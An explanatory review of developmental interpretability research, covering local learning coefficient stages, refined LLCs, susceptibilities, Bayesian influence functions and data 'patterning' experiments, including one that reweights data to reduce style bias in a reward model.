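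Defining the stages by behavior first also avoids the problem of chance matches. For the mouse that looks for cheese, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* defined phases by plateaus in the regret and then estimated the LLC in each. Another approach is to derive a consequence of stages before looking for it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) predicted that the influence of training examples peaks at transitions.

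### Do simpler measures find the same stages?

In the regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with two measures of curvature, the Hessian's trace and its largest eigenvalues. From about 20,000 steps the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about 120,000 steps it rose while the LLC was falling. The Hessian measures showed only one of the four stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues think this is probably because a few steep directions dominate these measures and hide changes in the many flatter ones.

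This shows that the LLC is not just another measure of curvature, at least in this network. It does not show that the LLC finds stages better, because the comparison treats the LLC's own boundaries as correct. The turn in the curvature at about 20,000 steps also matches a change in the network's behavior. At about 23,000 steps, the network stopped getting better at using the later pairs in each sequence. Someone who started from the Hessian could have reported a boundary at that turn and noted that the LLC missed it.

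Results from other networks are mixed. In the grokking experiments of Cullen and colleagues, the trace of the Hessian followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition. Hoogland and colleagues cite a study by Angelica Chen and colleagues in which the Fisher information spiked as a language model developed attention to syntax. A fair comparison would use each measure to find boundaries, then check those boundaries against independently identified changes.

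Researchers can also identify stages by tracking the loss and testing particular skills. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) did this for transformers that learn small algebraic systems from examples in the prompt. The models first learned where the punctuation goes, then that combining two elements gives another element of the same system. Next they learned to copy facts from the prompt, first word for word and later with the two elements swapped. The same sequence recurred across random seeds and training settings.

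That approach requires researchers to know which skills to test. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the LLC's main advantage is that it can detect a change before anyone understands the mechanism. This would be valuable for alignment, where the most worrying changes may be ones nobody thought to test for. But the LLC curve doesn't show what has changed. Hoogland and colleagues also expect only large changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the curve.

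### Why does the LLC sometimes fall?

In both networks, the LLC fell during some stages while the loss continued to improve. Under both the Bayesian account of transitions and the rival account based on saddle points, we would expect the LLC to rise as the loss falls. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical account of these stages is an open problem.

One possibility is that the networks really become simpler. In the regression transformer, zeros in the normalization layers make many other weights irrelevant, which should lower the LLC. Similarly, if a matrix loses one independent component and the next matrix has 64 outputs, 64 weights no longer matter and the LLC falls by 32. This happened without weight decay, so no explicit penalty pushed the weights toward zero.

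However, the exact LLC falls only if the collapse is complete. In the embedding layer, for example, the weakest component still accounted for 2.9% of the variance. Sampling at a finite scale could give the same estimate as if such a component were missing, so the fall in the estimate might be real at that scale but absent from the exact LLC in Watanabe's theorem.

The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed to the fall in the LLC. The regression transformer's learning rate rose steadily for the first 250,000 steps and then declined, so it was rising for most of the time the LLC was falling, between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates led to lower LLC estimates in an image classifier. Repeating the run at a constant rate would show how much of the fall is due to the schedule. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression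 Transformers*, Carroll and colleagues link the fall to the collapse and call such periods collapse stages.

The schedule can't explain the fall in the language model's LLC between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, because the model's learning rate was constant. The blog post says this fall "remains mysterious", and the journal version suggests it may involve interactions between heads. The fall also depends on the text used for the estimate. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measured the same network's LLC on other datasets. The overall sequence of stages stayed the same, but the fall flattened out on children's stories, several natural languages and computer code. On the remaining datasets it came somewhat earlier, between 5,500 and 8,000 steps.

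The fall could even be an artifact of the estimator, because the language model was never at a minimum of the loss. The blog post calls using the LLC at such checkpoints a "slight sleight of hand". Cai's formula implies that a constant gradient of length 1 would lower the estimate by nearly 5 at the sampler settings reported for this model. A temporary increase in the gradient could therefore look like a simplification of the network. Plotting the gradient's length next to the LLC would be an easy way to check this.

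### A transformer that sorts lists

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied a network simple enough to inspect directly. It had one layer with two attention heads and learned to sort lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, a head finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one and copies it. The test is not fully independent, because one author was affiliated with Timaeus and Hoogland supervised the project.

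Urdshals and Urdshals chose the stage boundaries by eye, using the loss, the LLC and pictures of what each head attends to and copies. In the first hundred steps or so, the network learned to sort and the LLC rose rapidly. Then the loss and the LLC stayed roughly flat while the two heads covered overlapping ranges of numbers. Finally, the heads divided the numbers between them, and both measures fell. The LLC also fell at this stage without weight decay. Urdshals and Urdshals note that they would have missed the stage with overlapping heads if they had placed boundaries only at peaks and troughs, which is how they understand Hoogland and colleagues' method.

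The fall in the LLC is easier to interpret here, because the pictures show a tidier solution in which the heads no longer duplicate each other's work. The LLC also tracked the useful change better than the circuit rank, which is the sum of the ranks of the matrices that describe each head. In a version without normalization layers, the circuit rank dropped early, while the network was still only 20% accurate. The LLC began to fall later, when the heads divided the numbers among themselves.

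But the LLC fell slightly even in a network with one head, which has no other head to divide the work with. Some changes also did not show up in the LLC. In a network with three heads, the third head switched at about step 5,900 from copying some of the numbers to suppressing the copying done by the other heads. The loss on lists of closely spaced numbers dropped at the same time, but neither the LLC nor the ordinary loss showed the switch. In another network, trained on a wider range of numbers, one head began handling the whole range late in training, and the LLC did not drop.

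Watching the networks develop did lead to a useful discovery. When neighboring numbers in the sorted lists were closer together, with an average gap of 2.2 instead of 4.7, the heads first divided the numbers between them but later stopped. One head then copied every number while the other suppressed copying. Urdshals and Urdshals suspected that the gaps caused this, so they trained networks on many datasets with different gaps.

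The variance of the gaps mattered as well as their average. In one series of datasets, whose average gaps were all between 5.0 and 5.2, one head did nearly all the sorting when the variance was 6.8 or less. With a variance between 7.6 and 10.5, the other head suppressed copying, and with a variance of about 10.8 or more, the heads divided the numbers between them. The outcome sometimes varied with the random seed, which Urdshals and Urdshals did not check systematically. But they changed the data and observed the effect on the network's structure, which is better evidence of a cause than a match between two curves. They identified the structures by inspecting the heads, not from the LLC.

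## Measuring individual components and their response to data

An LLC curve for a whole network doesn't show which part changed, and it can hide a change because a fall in one part may cancel a rise in another. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* compares four training runs of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model. The whole-network LLC never fell in some of these runs, although Hoogland and colleagues had seen it fall in all five of theirs. But in all four, the estimates for the heads that memorize common phrases began to fall after the second stage.

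The problem probably gets worse in larger models. In *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Murfet said that nobody expects to see hundreds of clear steps in a large model's curves, so researchers need a way to look more closely.

### The refined LLC

The weight-refined LLC is the LLC computed when only the weights of one component vary and all other parameters stay fixed at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC instead uses the loss on a chosen dataset, such as computer code. Combining the two gives, for example, the LLC of one attention head on code.

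The estimator needs only two changes. The sampler updates v while holding u fixed, and it computes both the gradients and the recorded losses on the chosen data.

Component values do not add up to the value for the whole network. For example, the loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2, but each parameter also has an LLC of 1/2 when we hold the other fixed, so the component values sum to 1.

Data refinement also makes the checkpoint less likely to be at a minimum of the loss. Training on mixed text doesn't minimize the loss on code alone, so that loss usually still has some slope at the checkpoint, which lowers the estimate.

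### How attention heads separate into types

The model has 16 attention heads. The researchers classified them without using the LLC, by ablating each head, looking at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checking where the head attends. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and eleven multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, usually three or four, sometimes with gaps between them.

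The heads' weight-refined LLC curves started out similar and then diverged. When a standard algorithm clustered the curves in each layer, the groups matched the head types. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with higher values, while the induction and bracket-matching heads ended with lower ones. This fits the idea that the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify a component.

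The clustering is weaker evidence than it sounds, since each layer has only eight curves and the researchers chose the number of groups by eye. The groups did carry over to the other three runs with few errors. But another method can distinguish the types with less computation. When the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a different text and ranked the heads by the resulting loss, they got nearly the same final order. Hoogland said in AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that other techniques could probably cluster the heads too.

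Changing the data gave more specific results. Code is full of repeated names and syntax, so the researchers expected induction heads to have higher values on code and multigram heads to have lower ones, and the estimates matched this expectation. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on the training data, but one had a much higher value on code, which suggested that it had specialized in patterns common in code. Ablation supported this because the tokens that depended most on this head involved more punctuation and special characters.

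On code, this head's curve also peaked several thousand steps later than the other's. The researchers checked the timing by ablating one head and watching in-context learning improve through the other, and found the same order. The measurement suggested a falsifiable claim, and a different method confirmed it.

### The multigram circuit

One head can memorize a simple multigram, but the researchers suspected complex ones require heads in both layers to work together. They also expected this cooperation to displace simple multigrams the heads had learned earlier. To track the simple multigrams, they trained a one-layer transformer and used its predictions as the data for a refined LLC. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimates for the first-layer multigram heads began to fall while the estimates for the second-layer multigram heads were still rising.

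The fall suggested that the first-layer heads were taking on a new job. *Differentiation and Specialization* reports three checks, all with standard interpretability tools:

- **Ablation.** At step 8,500, one first-layer head mattered for completing words such as "transactions" and "Fitzgerald". By the end of training it mattered for closing brackets and quotation marks, as did a head in the second layer.
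- **Path patching.** This method ablates a head's output only where one other head reads it. Cutting the first-layer multigram heads off from the second-layer bracket head raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the expected time. At the end of training it had little effect on brackets that weren't nested.
- **Composition scores.** These are calculated from the weights and measure how strongly a later head reads what an earlier one writes. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers rose together from about step 8,500.

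The researchers named this cooperation the multigram circuit. They believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language.

This is the best evidence so far that component-level measurements can lead to a discovery, because the circuit was new and ablation confirmed a central part of it. The confirmation is strongest for nested brackets and one second-layer head. Hoogland told AXRP that the team still didn't fully understand the model. Ablations at successive checkpoints might also have revealed the same change.

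### Susceptibility

The refined LLC needs new samples for every choice of data. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a quantity that reuses the same samples for any data. It is based on magnetic susceptibility in physics, the rate at which a material's magnetization responds to a weak external field. In a network, a small change in the training data corresponds to the field.

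Let φ be the rise in the training loss L when only one component moves away from the checkpoint. Now mix a small proportion h of new data into the training data. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ under the localized posterior changes with h, divided by nβ. Baker and colleagues proved that

χ = −Cov[φ, L′ − L],

where L′ is the loss on the new data. The covariance uses only the original posterior, so nobody has to retrain the network or sample again with the new mixture. L′ can even be the loss on a single token in its context, which gives every token its own susceptibility for each component.

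Suppose a network has two components, A and B, with one weight each, and its training data are half code and half prose. Moving A's weight by a raises the loss on code by 3a² and the loss on prose by a². Moving B's weight by b raises both by 2b². With nβ = 2 and γ = 2, both a and b have variance 0.1. For A, φ is 2a², and the loss on code rises by a² more than the average loss. The covariance of 2a² and a² is 0.04, so A's susceptibility to code is −0.04.

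| Component | Rise in code loss | Rise in prose loss | Weight-refined LLC estimate | Susceptibility to code | Susceptibility to prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3a² | a² | 0.4 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| B | 2b² | 2b² | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer. Mixing in 10% more code lowers the average of φ for A from 0.200 to 0.192. Dividing this change by nβ·h = 0.2 gives −0.038. A and B can be distinguished by their susceptibilities but not by their LLC estimates.

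Baker and colleagues interpret a negative susceptibility to mean that the component helps to predict the token, which they call expression. They interpret a positive one as suppression, meaning that the component works against the token. The second interpretation needs care because, in the example, A's susceptibility to prose is positive even though moving A raises the loss on prose, which shows that A helps there. The susceptibility is positive because A helps less with prose than with the average text.

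A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. In Baker and colleagues' calculation, only the component varies in most of these averages, but the whole network varies in the average of L′ − L. In the example, this leaves A's values unchanged but gives B values of +0.02 for code and −0.02 for prose. B treats code and prose alike, so these values come entirely from A.

### Recovering a known circuit

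Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the same small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation among tokens.

The first combination weighted all heads about equally and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets were at the positive end, and spaces and the beginnings of words were at the negative end. Baker and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to divide text into words.

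The complication in the calculation suggests a simpler explanation. One head is a small part of the network, so moving the whole network should change the loss on a token much more than moving one head. That larger change enters every head's susceptibility with the same sign. Word endings are usually easy to predict, so their loss has much room to rise when the network is disturbed. The first combination may therefore mostly measure how fragile each prediction is and carry little information about individual heads.

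The second combination accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it was more informative. It gave positive weights to the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, and negative weights to all the others. If the signs were random, the chance of dividing a layer's eight heads correctly would be 1 in 128. The same division appeared in all four training runs. A third combination partly matched the bracket-matching heads.

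The method thus recovered the induction circuit without the researchers specifying it in advance. This is a good check, but the circuit was already known, and ablation had identified its parts. Baker and colleagues also found that a token's susceptibility correlated very little with the rise in its loss after ablation. Susceptibilities therefore contain different information from ablation, though a low correlation doesn't show that the information is useful.

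### The spacing fin

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows the same susceptibilities through training. Each token in context has 16 of them, one for each head, so it is a point in a 16-dimensional space. The paper plots these points with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighboring points close together when reducing the number of dimensions.

The picture looks like a long, thin body that thickens as the induction circuit forms. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second combination's share of the variation among repeated phrases rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. This again recovers something that was already known.

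The new finding is that a group of spaces and line breaks separates from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoins it as a kind of fin. Tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and tokens farther out tend to follow longer runs of them. Wang and colleagues infer that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they cannot fully explain how it works.

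The evidence that the model counts spaces is weak. After a long run of spaces, another space becomes easier to predict, and susceptibilities could vary with predictability even if nothing in the model counts. The earlier ablation work gives some independent support for a structure that handles spaces. At step 8,500, one first-layer head spread its attention across the preceding spaces, but it had largely stopped doing so by the end of training, when the fin was still present. A direct test would be to ablate groups of heads and see whether the model gets worse at predicting where a run of spaces ends. The fin may not appear in other models, because this model's small vocabulary makes separate spaces unusually common.

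### Clusters of tokens in Pythia

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to Pythia, a family of public language models of different sizes trained on the same collection of text. Most of their results come from the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbors, and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

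The search found 510 clusters. The same token often appeared in different clusters depending on its use. For example, asterisks used for multiplication were separate from those that mark italics, and opening quotation marks were separate from closing ones. Different tokens with similar roles, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would", appeared together. A language model labelled the clusters and people reviewed the labels. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

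Gordon and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the clusters. The probabilities of each token after each context form a huge table, which can be broken down into independent patterns called modes. For example, three equally common contexts might end in a full stop, with the first always followed by a capitalized word, the second always by a line break, and the third by either with equal probability. The table for these contexts has two modes. All three contexts share the first mode, while the second contrasts capitalized words with line breaks and has no weight on the third context.

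A token's susceptibility is provably a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes. The weights depend only on the data, so tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. However, nobody can compute the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation, so the link between a particular cluster and a particular mode is a hypothesis.

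Gordon and colleagues tested whether their clusters depend on the loss landscape by repeating the analysis with plain random noise in place of posterior samples. The test matters because at their settings (nβ = 3, γ = 300) the pull toward the checkpoint outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below 100, so the sampler could have been doing little more than adding noise. The noise version still found 288 clusters, but they were smaller and less varied, and it did not separate opening from closing quotation marks. Much of the structure therefore appears without any information from the loss landscape, though the landscape does add some.

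**Do other methods find the same patterns?** Sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, are trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning. Gordon and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia, since none were available for the smaller model. They counted a match if a feature was unusually active on at least 80% of a cluster's sampled tokens, and found one for 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%). Most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters.

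Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this rate. A token can activate several features but belongs to only one cluster, which could make the rate too low. But many clusters consist of a single token in similar contexts, and a feature that only detects that token could match them. Running the same comparison on the 288 noise clusters would help show how meaningful the rate is. The unmatched half could include patterns that autoencoders miss, but also clusters that don't correspond to anything the model uses.

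**Does it work in larger models?** The number of clusters fell with size.

| Pythia model | Components measured | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 32 | 510 |
| 31 million | 56 | 358 |
| 70 million | 56 | 254 |
| 160 million | 158 | 311 |
| 410 million | 410 | 241 |
| 1.4 billion | 410 | 249 |

Larger models predict text better and presumably respond to more patterns, so the fall probably comes from the method. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling gets harder in more dimensions, distances get noisier, and responses to many patterns become hard to tell apart. Most of the patterns they found in larger models had already appeared in the smallest model.

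In the larger models, the original 510 clusters also held together much better than random sets of tokens. This is a weak test, because tokens that are identical or play similar roles should stay closer than random ones in almost any reasonable measurement. No ablations confirm that the clusters correspond to separate mechanisms, so they are best treated as candidates.

### What the method adds, and what it costs

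Ablation can show that a head matters for a token, and a sparse autoencoder can show which features are active. Neither method provides a theory of how the result would change if the training data changed. A susceptibility is defined as a response to such a change. Wang and colleagues point out that it approximates, up to a factor of nβ, the rate at which a component's weight-refined LLC changes as the data shift. For a Bayesian learner, that is related to the error on new examples. The relationship can also be used in reverse, to look for changes in the data that would produce a desired structure.

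Murfet made a similar argument to The Cognitive Revolution. He is enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders and expects work on each approach to inform the other, but he said that autoencoders lack a mathematical foundation connecting them to generalization, so it is unclear whether circuits found with them would survive further training. He acknowledged that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing circuits, as experiments so far suggest. The advantage of susceptibilities is also mostly theoretical so far, since it relies on the Bayesian account and on the checkpoint remaining a minimum as the data change.

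Susceptibilities also don't require a structure to be confined to a few attention heads. The spacing fin, if it is real, would be hard to find by ablating heads one at a time.

The main cost is that each component needs its own round of sampling. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as

m·C·(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C is the number of samples (around 100), T is the cost of a training step, k is the number of datasets and F is the cost of evaluating the network once. Ablating every component on the same datasets costs about m·k·F. If a training step costs three evaluations and there are 13 datasets, susceptibilities cost about 120 times as much.

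Computing per-token susceptibilities for the small language model at the final checkpoint of four runs took 50 hours on 16 GPUs, or 200 GPU-hours per run. Training the model once had taken about 6 GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues estimate that measuring all 384 attention heads at one checkpoint costs around $2,000 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and $5,000 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 GPUs for up to five days per model. Preliminary work suggests that measuring only some of the heads could reduce the cost significantly without losing much of the signal.

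## Choosing training data to change what a network learns

In most of the work described so far, researchers measured a network and then interpreted the measurements. Intervention is a harder test because they must make their prediction before seeing the result. They use the theory to choose a change in the training data, predict which internal structure it will strengthen or weaken, and then retrain the network to check.

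An intervention can still succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory. For example, a network won't learn to copy repeated phrases if every repeated phrase is deleted from its training text, and researchers can predict this without a posterior. Interventions are most informative when researchers use the theory to choose data that common sense would not suggest, or when they also try a selection method that needs less compute.

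### Which training examples matter

The surest way to measure how a training example affects a network is to retrain the network without it. Doing this for every example takes too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from a single trained network with an influence function. The classical version multiplies the slope of the loss on the training example by the slope of the loss on a test example, then divides by the curvature of the total training loss.

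Suppose the two slopes are 2 and 3 in some direction and the curvature is 100. Giving the training example slightly more weight then changes the test loss at a rate of −(2 × 3)/100 = −0.06, so the example helps. In a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the curvature. If the constant is 10, a flat direction with the same slopes contributes −0.6 and the curved one only −0.055, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

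Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the division. Their Bayesian influence function is

BIF = −Cov[ℓᵢ, φ],

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the training example, φ is the loss on the test example, and the covariance is over parameters sampled near the checkpoint. If the two losses rise and fall together as the parameters move, training on one example should help with the other. This is almost the same as a susceptibility, except that φ is the loss on a test example and not the contribution of one component. The arbitrary choice doesn't disappear, though. When the local posterior is close to Gaussian, the leading term is the classical formula, with the localization strength as the added constant.

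Kreer and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with about two million parameters. They retrained it on many random subsets of the images and measured how well the predicted losses correlated with the actual ones. Over five repetitions, the Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, the strongest classical approximation. Both beat two methods that need less compute, including GradSim, which multiplies the slopes and ignores curvature. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network. It also made better predictions when they fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The Bayesian method was much faster on the largest models they timed, but retraining those would have taken too much compute, so its accuracy there is unknown.

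### Does an example's influence change during training?

Classical influence functions give each example a single score at the end of training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* argues that this is a mistake if networks learn in stages. Suppose the posterior is moving from one solution to another and has put a share π of its weight on the new one. The covariance between two losses then includes the term

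π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ,

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the two solutions' losses on examples i and j. The factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when the weight is evenly split and about 0.05 when the split is 95 to 5. Influence should therefore peak during a transition, especially between examples on which the two solutions differ most. It can also change sign.

The researchers checked this in a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The dog example at first helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, but became harmful once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave curves similar in shape to those for the measured influence. Removing the dog for only 100 passes through the data affected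 the cat most when done at about pass 6,000, which is also when the measured influence peaked.

This is good evidence that the timing of data matters, but it doesn't favor the Bayesian explanation over others. The researchers derived the same curves from the equations of gradient descent, without using a posterior, and classical influence functions showed a similar trend. They also chose the sampler settings whose results agreed best with retraining. A sampler held close to one checkpoint would rarely visit two separate solutions, so the peaks it measures may not come from the π(1 − π) term.

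In the smallest Pythia model, influence among tokens that continue a repeated phrase began to grow at about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then fell. Early in training, learning from opening brackets improved the model's predictions of closing brackets, and vice versa, but later it made them worse. The researchers also trained a similar model and saved it every 100 steps. In that model, the standard score for induction heads began to rise just before the influence did, so influence gave no early warning that the heads were forming. But giving repeated phrases extra weight sped up the heads' formation much more when done as the circuit was starting to form than when done earlier. A single score from the end of training could not have shown when to intervene.

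### How patterning works

Attribution estimates the effects of a given dataset. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reverses this with a five-step procedure for calculating the dataset from a desired effect.

1. Train a network and choose the quantities to change, such as the contribution of each attention head or the loss on some test set.
2. Sample parameters near the checkpoint and compute the susceptibility of each quantity to each training example.
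3. Arrange these numbers in a response matrix χ, with one row per quantity and one column per example. For a small change dh in the weights of the examples, the quantities change by dμ = χ·dh, up to a constant factor.
4. Choose a target dμ and compute dh = χ⁺·dμ. The pseudo-inverse χ⁺ gives the smallest change in the weights that produces the target. If no change produces it exactly, χ⁺ gives the closest match.
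5. Reweight the data and train again from the start.

Suppose there are two quantities, A and B, and three kinds of data.

| | Code | Prose | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Effect on B | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The obvious way to raise A, changing the weight of code by +1 and dialogue by −1, raises A by 2 but also raises B by 1. To raise A by 3 and leave B unchanged, the pseudo-inverse gives +1 for code, +1 for prose and −2 for dialogue. The extra prose cancels the effect of the code on B. In practice, one would multiply these changes by a small number, such as 0.1, because the calculation holds only for small changes.

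The calculation applies to the posterior, not to gradient descent, so each retraining experiment also tests the link between the two.

### Speeding up or blocking the induction circuit

Wang and Murfet's first experiment used the small two-layer language model from the earlier studies. Baker and colleagues had found that the second main pattern in its susceptibilities separates the induction circuit from the other heads. When the target is one of these patterns, the pseudo-inverse amounts to reweighting each token according to its score on that pattern. For the tokens most strongly associated with induction, Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and they trained four models at each setting.

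With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and copied more strongly. Models trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The second pattern accounted for 2.96% of the variation in susceptibilities in a normally weighted model and 0.98% in one with a weight of 0.

Every effect was in the predicted direction, but anyone could have predicted those directions by common sense. Aoyama and colleagues had already prevented induction heads from forming by reducing repetition in the text, without computing any susceptibilities. A better test would compare the calculated weights with a simple rule that finds repeated pairs of tokens. Calculating the weights took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once. Setting the weight to 0 also had the side effect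 of changing the responses to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. All three altered settings gave a higher loss on ordinary text than normal weights did.

Wang and Murfet also edited the data by hand to test the "spacing fin", the group of space tokens that stands apart in a plot of the model's susceptibilities. When they collapsed long runs of spaces into single spaces, the fin lost its shape. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin appeared for brackets. The plots therefore change with patterns in the data, though this doesn't show that the model counts spaces.

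### Choosing between two bracket rules

The other experiment is a better test because the right data were not obvious. Small transformers learned to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could reach perfect training accuracy either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, since only a network that just compares counts would accept them.

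Since both rules fit the data perfectly, the posterior should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one rule more than that of the other. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 sequences in 30 existing networks and compared the three networks that had most clearly learned nesting with the three that had most clearly learned counting. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

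- **Almost nested:** correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of these should raise the LLC of the nesting rule and so favor counting.
- **Almost equal:** the counts differ by two, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones. More of these should raise the LLC of the counting rule and so favor nesting.

They then wrote rules to generate thousands more of each kind and trained 100 networks on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

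| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested sequences | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal sequences | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested sequences, all 100 networks learned to count. This is surprising, because near misses might be expected to teach a network to check nesting more carefully. The shift in the other direction was weaker, but still at least 2.7 standard errors if the 100 runs were independent. That is only roughly true, because the runs shared seeds and orderings. Wang and Murfet suggest that the almost-nested data had more effect because such sequences are rarer. About 500 in 100,000 random sequences are almost nested, compared with 3,700 that are almost equal.

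They also estimated the LLC of 15 existing networks on each dataset. As predicted, adding almost-nested sequences raised the LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly changed it for those that count. Adding almost-equal sequences was predicted to raise the LLC of the counting networks, but the LLC fell in all the networks, and it fell most in those that check nesting. The difference in LLC between the two rules still moved in the predicted direction, and the retrained networks also shifted as predicted. The preference for a lower LLC therefore correctly predicted the direction of the shift in both cases, but the susceptibilities correctly predicted the change in LLC only for the almost-nested sequences.

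Wang and Murfet derived the final datasets indirectly from the pseudo-inverse. They simplified the formula, inspected the highest-scoring sequences and described them by hand. For the almost-equal data, some of the most extreme sequences were correctly nested and hard for them to interpret, so they used incorrectly nested ones instead. A useful control would add the same number of other near misses, chosen without susceptibilities.

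### Removing style bias from a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. In RLHF, a reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which a judge preferred one answer to the other. In open datasets, judges preferred the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs, and reward models exaggerate this into a strong preference for length. Many also favor lists, headings and other formatting.

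The team trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork dataset. They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts with correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard comparisons. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three types of comparison.

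The quantities to change were the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The target was (2, −1, −2), which means a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on the other two. Each training pair j received the weight

ρⱼ = 1 + α·(χ⁺·dμ)ⱼ,

where α sets the strength of the change. The team chose the target and α = 250 after trying several combinations. For 5.3% of the pairs the weight came out negative, so they swapped the preferred and rejected answers and used the weight's absolute value. They also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five seeds.

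| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-loss target, the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style. But it got no better at recognizing correct answers, since accuracy rose 14.2 points on Hard but fell 14.0 on Easy and slightly on Normal. Nearly all of the improvement was in chat, mathematics and safety, while accuracy on code didn't change.

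The evaluation is also partly circular, because the team computed the weights from the same benchmark they used to measure success. RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, is a more independent check, although the team consulted it when choosing the settings. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell with both targets.

The largest side effect was on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is to answer, but accuracy on the Easy version of these comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for the cause in the weights assigned to training pairs and found 2,112 pairs in which the judge had preferred a full answer to a much shorter refusal. The average weight of these pairs was only 0.27, and 27.3% had swapped labels, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. Resetting the 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the drop from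 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on Hard.

This diagnosis is perhaps the most encouraging part of the study. The team traced an unwanted behavior to a small, recognizable set of examples and confirmed the explanation by retraining. The weights also made sense in that pairs other researchers had built to counter style bias received more weight than average.

The weights also raised Hard accuracy in related models without any new susceptibilities, by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and by 13.6 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture, the gain was only 2.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. Reuse matters because computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and each new target requires another training run.

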